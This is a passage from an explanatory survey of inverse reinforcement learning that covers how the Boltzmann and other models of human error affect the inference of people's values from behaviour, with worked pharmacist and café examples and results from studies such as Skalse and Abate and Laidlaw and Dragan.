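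How much extra code is needed depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the realistic pair, and that pair would then be the simplest under Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which basic steps such as reversing a sign take little code, but they rely on intuition to judge how little is enough. They also consider other measures of complexity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the pair with zero rewards, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another in others.

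### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong infer from this that people share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. One such assumption is that pharmacists don't want to harm patients, which rules out the perverse account. Another is that an anxious person exaggerates risks. Asking the pharmacist doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because the answer is also behavior, and the observer has to assume that people usually tell the truth about what they want.

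These assumptions can also come from inspecting how the person makes decisions. In one of Mindermann and Armstrong's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Instead of folding, Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, think from his confidence that he will win, and want to flatter him by losing. These explanations combine opposite goals with opposite beliefs. Someone who could inspect the procedure in Alice's head could see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence, and whether it made her call when she expected to win or when she expected to lose. But they would first have to know which parts of her brain represent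 the cards, Bob and winning.

### Learning the planner from examples

An observer might instead learn from data what mistakes people tend to make. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people, assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This isn't enough, because a person could consistently act against their own interests, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one method, the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks, uses them to learn how the person plans, and then infers the rewards in other tasks. In the other, the observer knows no rewards but assumes that the person is close to rational.

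The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave too much weight to immediate rewards, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type had a version that made random errors and one that didn't. A neural network served as the planner, and each method learned from 8,000 examples. The score for an inferred reward function was the true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing it, as a percentage of the maximum.

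The network's average score over all types was 89.5 percent when it learned from tasks with known rewards, and 86.4 percent when it had no known rewards and started as a nearly rational planner. Both scores were higher than those of networks trained on the fixed assumption that people follow the Boltzmann model (79.7 percent) or are perfectly rational (67.0 percent).

Without known rewards or a rational starting point, the score fell to 2.6 percent. Yet this version predicted people's behavior best. For people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72 percent of moves on new grids, compared with 64 percent for the network that started off nearly rational. Its score for inferred rewards was the same for every type of person, which suggests it had learned to ignore rewards and copy behavior, much like Mindermann and Armstrong's planner that ignores rewards.

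Shah and colleagues were cautious about their success because neural networks plan imprecisely. When the simulated people were perfectly rational, an exact planner that assumed rationality scored 98.1 percent, against 86.9 percent for the network that had learned from known rewards. The researchers concluded that this loss of precision was much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. The exact planner always did better when the simulated people had systematic biases but made no random errors, which supports that conclusion. When they did make random errors, the exact planner usually did worse, and in two cases it scored below 9 percent while the network scored 79 percent or more. The tasks were simple simulations, and both methods assume that a person has the same biases in every task, which may well be false of real people.

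### The cost of a slightly wrong model

Any model of a person will be wrong to some degree, so it matters which errors affect the inferred values. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) identified these errors for three common models: perfect rationality, the Boltzmann model, and maximum causal entropy, which assumes that people seek reward but also put some weight on keeping their choices random.

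They call a model robust to an error if an observer who uses it is still certain to infer an equivalent reward function from unlimited data. The model must also give the right answer when it contains no error, and the person must never do anything that it treats as impossible. "Equivalent" can mean that the inferred and true rewards rank all policies in the same order, or only that they agree on which policies are best. The robust cases are:

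| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the whole ranking | Errors that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | A wrong β, and nothing else | Any error, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness, and nothing else | No simple description |
| Perfect rationality | None | None |

Choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in value, so assuming the wrong β changes the inferred sizes of the differences but not the ranking of the options. An observer who assumes twice the true β, for example, will halve every difference. An observer who assumes the same β for two people will conclude that the more erratic one has less at stake.

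The result also requires β to be the same in every situation, which is unlikely if some decisions are harder than others. Suppose checking is always worth 8 more than skipping, but β is 0.25 for clear prescriptions and 0.05 for scrawled ones. The pharmacist will check 88 percent of the clear prescriptions and 60 percent of the scrawled ones. An observer who uses 0.25 for both will correctly infer that checking is better in each case, but will estimate the difference for scrawled prescriptions as 1.6 instead of 8. If there were time to check only one kind, the observer would wrongly favor the clear ones.

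The anxious pharmacist is a worse problem for the Boltzmann model. This pharmacist usually checks even though skipping would be better by their own values, so the best action is not the most common one. The observer will therefore misidentify even the best policy.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to a wrong account of where actions lead. Skalse and Abate show more generally that a model is not robust to any error in the discount factor, however small, if potential-based shaping leaves its predictions unchanged and, in at least one state, the person's choice affects what happens next. A model is also not robust to any error about where actions lead if its predictions stay the same when rewards shift between an action's possible results without changing its expected reward. Most natural models meet these conditions.

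Suppose a wrong dose causes a loss of 1,000 a year later, and the pharmacist discounts by 10 percent a month (γ = 0.9). The loss counts for about 282 when the pharmacist decides whether to check. An observer who assumes a monthly discount of 1 percent will infer a loss of about 319 instead of 1,000 and mistake the pharmacist's impatience for low stakes.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in a model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. They measure the difference between the inferred and true rewards on a scale from 0 (equivalent) to 1 (maximally different). If the model has any error in the discount factor or in where actions lead, however small, the difference cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, a level at which the two rewards have almost nothing in common.

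An odd reward function for the heart-drug pharmacist shows how this can happen. It adds a bonus of 99,000 for each skipped check that leads to an injury and a penalty of 1,000 for each one that doesn't. If the chance of injury is 1 in 100, the bonus and penalty cancel out (0.01 × 99,000 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0), so an observer who assumes that figure can't tell whether the reward function includes them. If the true chance is 1.1 in 100, they add an average of 100 to the reward for skipping a check, far more than the 11 the pharmacist would otherwise expect to lose. A program that had inferred this reward function would then skip every check.

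Nobody is likely to have such values, and some of the negative results disappear if the observer can rule them out. Suppose the observer knows that the loss from a wrong dose is the only unknown. Using 1 in 100 instead of 1.1 in 100 then gives an estimated loss of 1,100 instead of 1,000, an error of just 10 percent. Skalse and Abate also proved that small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but the proof relies on people who barely care either way. Someone who checks 50.1 percent of the time has the opposite preference to someone who checks 49.9 percent of the time, and an observer could easily confuse the two.

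Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also found that a tiny error in the model can ruin the inference, but only by constructing a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer happens to see. Under milder conditions, they proved that:

expected squared error in the inferred rewards ≤ (2/c) × average gap between the person and the model

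The gap measures how far the person's choice probabilities differ from the model's (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence), averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c depends on how sharply the choice probabilities change with the rewards. Roughly, the proof requires that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where this kind of condition fails. But in their tests on grids and a Moon-landing video game, with simulated biases and with data from real people, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

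The two sets of results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward function. This assumption removes the ambiguity that allows the bonus and penalty to cancel out. Better models of people therefore lead to better estimates of their values if the observer already knows roughly what form those values take.

An observer who knows a person's bias may learn more from that person than from a rational one. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone choosing a path near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one is larger.

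## The Boltzmann model of human error and its critics

Observers rarely know which biases a person has, so most of them use the Boltzmann model. Theorists have derived its formula in at least three ways. Each derivation gives the parameter β a different meaning, and only one makes it a measure of epistemic difficulty.

### Three derivations

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the formula to the psychologist Duncan Luce. Under Luce's rule, every option has a positive "desirability", and the probability that people choose it is its share of the total. If desirability is the exponential of reward, the result is the Boltzmann formula with β at 1. The economist Daniel McFadden later explained where the randomness might come from. In his model, each option's value has a part that the observer can see and a random part that only the person can see, and the person always picks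 the option with the highest total. If the random parts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the observer will see Boltzmann choices with β equal to 1/σ, where σ is the scale of the random part.

A pharmacist with a β of 0.25 has a σ of 4, so the hidden part of each option's value typically varies by about 5. When this pharmacist skips a check that seems to the observer to be worth 8 more than skipping, something the observer can't see, such as a phone call from the doctor, has made skipping better. On this account, β measures how much the observer is missing and has nothing to do with how hard the decision is for the pharmacist.

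The second derivation uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. Suppose a person maximizes expected reward plus σ times the entropy of their own choices. If σ is 4, a pharmacist who values checking at −2 and skipping at −10 would score −2 by always checking and about −3.2 by flipping a coin. The highest possible score, about −1.5, comes from checking 88 percent of the time, which is the rate the Boltzmann formula gives when β is 1/4. Machine-learning researchers took up this approach after work by Brian Ziebart and colleagues in 2008. Rawat and Rust object that it isn't clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own choices. A more modest reading is that the randomness is in the observer's model, which assumes as little as possible while matching the person's average behavior.

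Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay published a third derivation in 2015, based on what economists call rational inattention. The person doesn't know what the options are worth but can find out more before choosing, at a cost of λ for each unit of uncertainty removed (again measured as entropy). Rawat and Rust report that the best plan leads to Boltzmann choices, with λ in place of σ, so β is the inverse of the cost of information. The plain formula applies when the options look equally good beforehand; otherwise, those that looked better get extra weight.

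Here β does measure difficulty. Suppose the pharmacist has to read a prescription closely to judge whether it needs a check, and each unit of information takes effort equivalent to 4 units of value. If a check is really worth 8 units more than skipping it, the pharmacist will check 88 percent of the time. If neater handwriting halves the effort, β doubles to 0.5 and the rate rises to 98 percent. Doubling the gap in value to 16 instead raises the rate by the same amount, because people read more carefully when more is at stake. The rate therefore depends on stakes divided by difficulty.

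A hospital could test this explanation by making prescriptions easier to read. β should rise if attention limits the pharmacist, and stay the same if phone calls cause the skipped checks. Records made under constant conditions can't distinguish the three derivations, since all three predict the same choices. The attention model also covers only a single decision. For a series of decisions, as Rawat and Rust note, it would have to account for what the person has learned so far.

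### Caring more or seeing more clearly

Choices reveal only the product of β and the gap in value, as the logarithm of the Boltzmann formula shows:

log(P(check) / P(skip)) = β × (V(check) − V(skip))

A pharmacist with a β of 0.25 and a gap of 4 checks 73 percent of the time. A colleague who cares twice as much (a gap of 8) and one who sees twice as clearly (a β of 0.5) both check 88 percent of the time. Offering more options wouldn't distinguish these two colleagues, because doubling β and halving every gap leaves every ratio of probabilities unchanged.

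An observer who already knows β can use errors to measure stakes. A perfectly rational pharmacist always checks, whether checking is better by 1 or by 8. One with a β of 0.25 checks 56 percent of the time in the first case and 88 percent in the second. *Human irrationality* proves more generally that in some problems, perfect choices reveal nothing about which of many reward functions a person has, while Boltzmann choices identify it completely. The paper also shows a simulated walker with β fixed at 100, whose route was closer to the perfect one when the rewards were 4 than when they were 1. Someone who didn't know β could have attributed the difference to a clearer view of the ground.

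A known change in the cost of a check can supply the missing scale. Suppose the cost rises by 4 and the pharmacist's rate of checking falls from 88 to 73 percent. The logarithm on the left side falls from 2 to 1, so each unit of cost is worth 0.25, which is β, and the original gap must have been 8. This assumes that β didn't change when the cost did. It also measures everything in units of that cost, so a pharmacist who minds all costs and all harms half as much will look half as rational. The gap of 8 is still p × L − c, so it doesn't separate the chance of an error from the harm the error would do.

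### The case for the model

The model's main attraction is that it allows for mistakes. An observer who assumes perfect rationality must rule out a pharmacist's true values after a single slip, whereas the Boltzmann model gives every action some probability. It also needs only one number besides the rewards, and its formula is easy to compute. Rawat and Rust point out that if the hidden part of each option's value followed a normal distribution instead, there would be no such formula and fitting the model would take far more computation.

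The same formula can describe many kinds of feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan showed in 2020 that an observer can treat each kind as a choice from a set of possible responses. Someone who stops a robot, for example, has chosen one stopping time over all the others. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses this approach for six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. Models built on rewards also need less data than models that copy behavior, and they tend to carry over better to new situations. A wrong β does not affect the inferred ranking of options, as long as the rest of the model is right.

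### Near-duplicate options

The rest of the model is often wrong, and economists have known about one flaw since at least 1960. If two routes around an obstacle are equally good, one on the left and one on the right, the model predicts that half of people will go left. If we add two more routes on the right that are almost the same as the original one there, the model predicts that only a quarter will go left.

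Bobu and colleagues tested this with 80 people recruited online, of whom 77 passed an attention check. In a version with one good route on each side, 47.5 percent went left. In a version with three similar routes on the right, 41 percent of 37 people went left. The Boltzmann model predicted 23 percent for this second version, which differs significantly from the result. Their alternative, LESS, divides each option's weight by the number of similar options around it and predicted 47.5 percent. The sample was too small to show that LESS is right, and neither model predicted that people would favor one of the three routes on the right.

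This flaw can distort estimates of stakes. Suppose a pharmacist checks half of all prescriptions, and an observer lists three almost identical ways to check but only one way to skip. If checking and skipping were worth the same, the model would predict checking 75 percent of the time, so with β at 0.25 the observer must conclude that checking is worth about 4.4 less than skipping. An observer who lists only one way to check will conclude that the two are worth the same.

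LESS does not always improve on the Boltzmann model. When 12 people guided a robot arm through three household tasks, LESS gave steadier results from single demonstrations in two of the tasks, as long as the program compared each demonstration with no more than about 100 alternatives. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model's results were steadier. Nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, so the experiment couldn't show which results were more accurate.

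### Errors that repeat

The Boltzmann model treats each error as independent of earlier ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who has taken route A to work four days in a row although route B is shorter. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model and is sure that the person just wants a short walk will predict route B on the fifth day as confidently as on the first. Real people have habits and consistent biases, so their past mistakes are a good guide to their future ones.

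Laidlaw and Dragan checked this against recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Even with the correct reward function, the Boltzmann model predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. Laidlaw and Dragan's own model assumes that people choose a whole policy, with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward, and then stick to it. By updating on a player's moves during a game of under three minutes, it predicted nearly as well as a program trained on far more human play.

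When the reward function is unknown, repeated errors are easy to mistake for preferences. Suppose the heart-drug pharmacist has never learned that one particular drug is risky and skips the check on it ten times in a row. If each skip were an independent accident with a 12 percent chance, the chance of ten in a row would be less than one in a billion. The observer will conclude that the pharmacist doesn't think the check is worth making, mistaking ignorance for low stakes. A model that includes habits makes the streak less surprising, but the observer still can't tell whether the habit comes from ignorance or indifference. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference but did not test this.

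### One β for every kind of feedback

Judging which of two robot movements is better is easier than steering the robot through a good one, so Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated a separate β for each kind of feedback. They gave a person a known reward function to pursue, such as points for crossing squares of certain colors, and found the β that best explained the person's responses. They then used that β to infer other reward functions, and could check the results because they had set those functions too.

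In simulations, this worked much better than setting β to 1 when people made many errors. Setting β too high did far more harm than setting it too low. If checking is worth 8 more than skipping, an observer who sets β at 0.25 will give a skipped check a probability of 12 percent. One who sets it at 1 will give it 0.03 percent, and a single slip will almost rule out the truth. An observer who sets β too low merely learns more slowly. (The error matters because the program had to choose from 1,000 candidate reward functions, so it couldn't freely rescale the rewards to make up for a wrong β.)

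The best kind of feedback also depended on β. Demonstrations were most informative when people made few errors, and comparisons were better when people made many.

Among people with systematic biases, fitting β improved the results for those who were short-sighted and those who cared only about the most intense moment of an experience, but not for optimists. It often did much worse than a model of the actual bias. In a study with seven real people, who demonstrated routes using deliberately slippery controls, fitting β improved what the program learned from the demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly.

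This calibration separates β from the size of the rewards, because the researchers set the rewards. But it measures β per assigned point, and nobody knows how many points a patient's safety is worth to a pharmacist. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard in some settings to get people to adopt an assigned goal.

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, goes further and lets β vary from one situation to the next. A pharmacist could then have a low β for scrawled prescriptions and a high one for clear ones, which is surely more realistic. But stakes in different situations are then no longer comparable, because whatever share of scrawled prescriptions the pharmacist checks, some β will make almost any gap in value between checking and not checking fit.

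### Biases that reveal more than perfect choice

A known bias can be informative, as with the optimist near the hole, so treating biases as noise throws information away. *Human irrationality* also simulates a driver with one of four reward functions, which differ in how much they value speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the program learned almost nothing. One who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and would otherwise merge. When the program accounted for this short-sightedness, it gained about as much information as if it had narrowed the four possibilities to two.

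In 20 randomly generated decision problems, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality tested, including Boltzmann noise, could make a person's rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias that shrinks large rewards and exaggerates losses. But when the program inferring the rewards wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise, its inferences could be worse than its guesses before observing any behavior. A program that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise.

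All of these people were simulated, and the program usually had an exact description of their bias. With real people, someone has to identify the bias, and they can't do that from behavior alone.

### Adjusting β for each comparison

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to look for bias. Their subject is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a program learns a reward function from their choices. For each comparison, the language model estimates D, the probability that the answer the person chose reflects a cognitive bias. β is then:

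β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

θ is the level of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how steeply it falls. Choices that look sound get a β near 1, and choices that look biased get one near 0. Suppose three people pick a biased answer and one picks the correct answer. With equal βs, the biased answer wins by three to one. If the biased choices each have a β of 0.1 and the correct one has a β of 0.9, the correct answer wins by 0.9 to 0.3.

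Horter and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions that tempt people into known errors, such as sticking too closely to a first number. No people took part. The researchers simulated raters who usually preferred the biased answer, then trained a language model on the results. On the larger set, with 2,900 test questions, it gave the correct answer this often:

| Biased choices per correct choice | β fixed at 1 | Adjusted β |
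|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any of this training, the model was right 42.4 percent of the time. Lower fixed values of β and random ones did no better than a β of 1, so the benefit came from discounting the right choices. The benefit depended heavily on how well the judge detected each bias. Correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85 percent accuracy, but by 1 point at most for the four that it detected less than 55 percent of the time.

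The adjusted β measures trust in a choice. It can't be the β of the Boltzmann model because it depends on which answer the person picked, so the two choice probabilities need not add up to 1. For example, if the correct answer is better by 2, a β of 0.9 gives the correct answer a probability of 86 percent and a β of 0.1 gives the biased answer 45 percent, for a total of 131 percent.

The method also doesn't separate difficulty from stakes. The judge looks for signs of bias, not for how much the person stands to lose. A pharmacist who insists on checking a drug with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 may be exaggerating the risk or may know that an error would be fatal. If the judge detects a bias, the program will discount the choice in either case. The method has moved the confusion into β and relies on a language model to resolve it. Horter and colleagues recognize that letting a language model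 overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but argue that they do so only where psychologists have shown that people choose less rationally.

### A separate β for each feature

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with the confusion more directly. Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The cup stays upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

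Merker and colleagues describe each movement by a set of features, such as the tilt of the cup and its distance from the laptop. Each feature has a weight, w, for how much the person cares about it, and its own β for how much attention they paid to it:

P(movement) ∝ exp(β₁ × w₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × w₂ × feature₂ + …)

If either β or w is zero for the laptop, the laptop has no effect on the movement. More demonstrations of the same kind cannot show which one is zero, so the robot asks.

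The program first uses simulations to estimate how much each feature would vary across demonstrations if the person were controlling it, then looks for features that vary more than that. A language model removes features that most people would consider irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations. When the program combines the old and new demonstrations, it gives the laptop feature a low β in the old ones and a high β in the new ones.

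Like the hospital's new labels, this experiment on the person changes one factor and leaves the other alone. If the cup now stays well away from the laptop, the person cares about the laptop and had overlooked it. If the distance still varies, they probably don't care. The inference fails if the question changes what people want, and someone who had never thought about the laptop may well decide that it must matter because the robot brought it up.

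In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this method recovered the reward function faster than asking about features at random. Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. On a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards, the learned reward function improved by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when the robot showed what it had learned so far before asking.

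Most of this small gain came from the change in β. Without that change, the demonstrations that followed the robot's explanation worsened the result by 0.017. When the researchers applied the same change to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanation was valuable mainly because it gave the program information about what the person was paying attention to.

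The study didn't test whether the robot can recognize when people really don't care about a feature. The researchers told participants at the start that all four features mattered, reminded them before each condition, and had the robot name the right feature every time. In ordinary use, the language model would probably remove an unimportant feature before the robot could ask about it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether a feature matters.

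Even a perfect answer would show only whether a person failed to notice a feature or didn't care about it. For features that people both notice and care about, the data still determine only the product β × w, and the researchers chose the high and low values of β by tuning them on simulated people. A robot that asks about the laptop can learn that the person wants to protect it, but it can't learn how much without knowing how reliably that person acts on what they want.

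## Programs that infer beliefs and values together

Merker and colleagues' robot had to ask about the laptop because demonstrations alone couldn't show whether a person had overlooked it or didn't care about it. Other programs are designed to infer both what people believe and what they want using only their behavior. A researcher specifies how any combination of beliefs and rewards would produce actions, and the program searches for the combinations that best explain what the person did. Many combinations can explain the same behavior equally well, so every such program needs a further assumption to choose among them, and the programs differ mainly in that assumption.

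### A closed café

Most of these programs use Bayes' rule:

P(beliefs, rewards | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, rewards) × P(beliefs, rewards)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible a combination was before the person did anything. The term before it, the likelihood, is how probable the person's actions would be if that combination were true. The likelihood usually comes from the Boltzmann formula, with each option's value calculated using the person's own beliefs.

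Suppose an office worker can walk to a sandwich shop by either of two streets. The longer one passes a café that is closed for repairs. One day she takes the longer street, walks past the café and eats at the sandwich shop. A week later the café reopens, a large sign outside her office announces the reopening, and she has lunch at the café.

An observer considers three explanations. The observer assumes that someone heading for the sandwich shop takes the longer street one time in five, and that someone heading for the café takes it nine times in ten. Once the café is open, someone who likes it eats there nine times in ten, and someone who dislikes it eats there one time in twenty.

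| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the walk | After the walk | Likelihood of the lunch | After the lunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the café | 80% | 20% | 59% | 5% | 7% |
| Likes it and knew it was closed | 10% | 20% | 7% | 90% | 17% |
| Likes it and did not know | 10% | 90% | 33% | 90% | 76% |

Each update multiplies the current probability by the likelihood, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. After the walk, the products are 0.16, 0.02 and 0.09, so "dislikes the café" is still the most probable. After the lunch, its probability falls to 7 percent and that of "did not know" rises to 76 percent.

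The lunch is evidence of the worker's tastes because the observer knows from the sign what she believes, so only her tastes are left to explain her choice. If she had walked past the open café and the observer wasn't sure she had seen the sign, she might dislike the café or might think it was still closed. The lunch doesn't change the odds that she knew of the closure a week earlier: "did not know" is 4.5 times as likely as "knew" both before and after it, and that ratio comes entirely from the walk and the priors.

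### Watching someone search

Psychologists call this approach Bayesian theory of mind when they use it to describe how people understand each other. In 2017, Chris Baker, Julian Jara-Ettinger, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested it with animations of a hungry student on a campus where food trucks park in two places, one hidden behind a building. In one animation, the student walks past a Korean truck until he can see a Lebanese truck in the hidden spot, then turns back and eats at the Korean one. The model infers that he wanted a third truck, a Mexican one, and hoped to find it there. People who watched the animations made similar judgments.

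The observer can separate the student's beliefs from his desires in this task because the map shows which spots he can see at each moment, and therefore when he learns what is parked there. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) points out that the model also assumed that the hidden facts never change and that the student is certain of them once he has looked. Because the student was a cartoon with no real desires, the experiment shows that the model's judgments match people's but does not show that those judgments are correct.

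Some later work avoids part of the problem. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes a program that lists every combination of goal and starting situation, and multiplies the weight of each by the likelihood of every action the agent takes. But the program assumes that the agent knows its surroundings perfectly. It can represent uncertainty about what the agent knows, but not a false belief, such as an office worker's belief that a closed café is open.

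*MMToM-QA* (2024), a test for machines, includes scenes in which a person passes a container, fails to find what they want elsewhere, and still doesn't go back and look inside. They may want a particular object but think it isn't there, or they may want a different object. Each question removes this ambiguity by supposing either the goal or the belief and asking about the other.

### False beliefs and temptation

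Evans and colleagues allowed for temptation as well as false beliefs. Their program estimates how much a diner likes each place to eat, which places she thinks are open, how random her choices are, how steeply she discounts the future, and whether she foresees her own weakness.

The discounting is hyperbolic, which means a reward after a delay of d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets the steepness. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A "naive" diner doesn't expect her preferences to change like this, so she sets out for the vegetarian cafe by the short route, passes a donut shop and gives in. A "sophisticated" diner expects that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

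The long way also leads past the closed noodle shop. If the diner was confident that it was open, the program infers that she probably likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, the program can't infer from her walk whether she does.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with those of people who saw the same walks. They told 120 people that the diner knew which places were open, and showed them two earlier trips that suggested she preferred the vegetarian cafe. These people rated temptation, either giving in to it or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Another 71 people got neither piece of information and wrote their own explanations, which favored false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. The program's three leading explanations were the same. It gave temptation less weight because temptation explains the walks only if the values of the donuts and the cafe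 fall within a narrow range.

In a third experiment, 50 people saw the diner choose donuts twice and take the long route to the vegetarian cafe once. The program calculated a 59 percent probability that she preferred the cafe, whereas a version that did not model temptation inferred that she preferred donuts. Of the participants, 54 percent thought she preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. This result is consistent with an even split, so it is weak evidence that people reason as the program does.

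The program can separate these causes because Evans and colleagues gave it a short list of possible mistakes and a range of plausible values for each unknown. As with the food trucks, the diner was invented, and the only test was whether the program agreed with human judges. Evans and colleagues say finding a better standard is a priority.

### Mistaken beliefs about how things work

People can also be wrong about what their actions will do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that someone who steers badly may be steering in a way that would work if the vehicle behaved as they expect. Their program first finds the beliefs about the controls that best explain the person's actions in tasks with known rewards. It then uses those beliefs to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

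This method could correct the earlier estimate, which put the pharmacist's loss from an injury at 556 instead of 1,000 because the observer had not realized that the pharmacist overestimated the risk under the new labels. Suppose the hospital runs a training simulator that deducts 1,000 points for an injury and 2 for a check. If β is 0.25 and the pharmacist checks 68 percent of newly labeled doses, a check must seem worth 3 points more than skipping it. The pharmacist must believe that the chance of an error is 0.005 (0.005 × 1,000 − 2 = 3). The observer can then use this figure to reanalyze the pharmacist's checks at work and get the correct loss of 1,000. This works only if the pharmacist cares about the points as intended and has the same beliefs about the labels in the simulator as at work.

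One known task isn't enough, because if a person always has the same target, a program can explain anything they do by supposing they think every action leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different targets, and in some tests they assumed that people's beliefs about the controls were not too far from the truth.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether their method could infer rewards only on simulated people moving around a grid. Their method learned the rewards accurately, while the standard method, which assumes that people understand the controls correctly, failed to learn them. A program that tried to learn beliefs and rewards together, without any tasks whose rewards were known, did better than chance but much worse than their method. They note that their method could in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually made the right beliefs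 too difficult to find.

Twelve real people then played *Lunar Lander*, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. They played as though gravity were weaker than it was, and the program's best explanation was that they imagined a slower game. When the program replaced their commands with ones that would have the effect they seemed to expect, they landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

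The improvement doesn't prove that the players had false beliefs. They may have understood the game but been too slow to keep up with it, and the assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30 percent. Reddy and colleagues accept that people who know the true rules may plan with simpler ones because the true ones are too demanding. Nobody knew what the players believed, so the researchers could judge the inferred beliefs only by how useful they were.

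### Foragers and fireflies

Inverse rational control, a method from neuroscience, assumes that an animal acts rationally on a possibly mistaken idea of its task. Wu and colleagues tried it on a simulated animal that moves between two boxes where food appears and disappears. A colored light on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether there is food inside. If a piece of food is worth 1, opening a box subtracts 0.3 from the animal's reward and each move subtracts 0.2.

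The researchers gave the animal false beliefs. For example, it thought food had a 20 percent chance of appearing in the first empty box at each step, when the true figure was 15 percent. After 5,000 steps, the program had to estimate these beliefs, the animal's costs, and its confidence at each moment that each box held food. The program alternated between working out what the animal probably believed at each step, given the current estimates, and adjusting those estimates to make the animal's actions more probable.

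The program's estimates were close, but the errors followed a pattern. It overestimated both how optimistic the animal was about finding food and how much it disliked opening a box. These errors offset each other, so an animal with the estimated beliefs and values behaved very much like the original. An observer can confuse the two pharmacists in the same way. Wu and colleagues expect more data to reduce the program's errors.

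The program could recover this much because the animal understood how the task worked and was wrong only about the numbers. The program also had access to the same colored lights the animal saw, and it measured every penalty relative to a food reward fixed at 1.

Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the method to smooth movement. Their simulated animals chase a "firefly" that flashes briefly and then disappears, so they must track its position from noisy impressions of their own motion. The program first learns the best way to act for a family of possible animals, each with its own beliefs and rewards, and then finds the one that best matches the animal it is observing. It recovered the simulated animals' actual beliefs and rewards about as accurately as the amount of data allowed. The researchers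 acknowledge that inferring beliefs and rewards together is "in general, an ill-posed problem", and that their solution depends on a sufficiently constrained model. This is a limitation because a real animal might not belong to the family the program has learned.

### Moving in order to see

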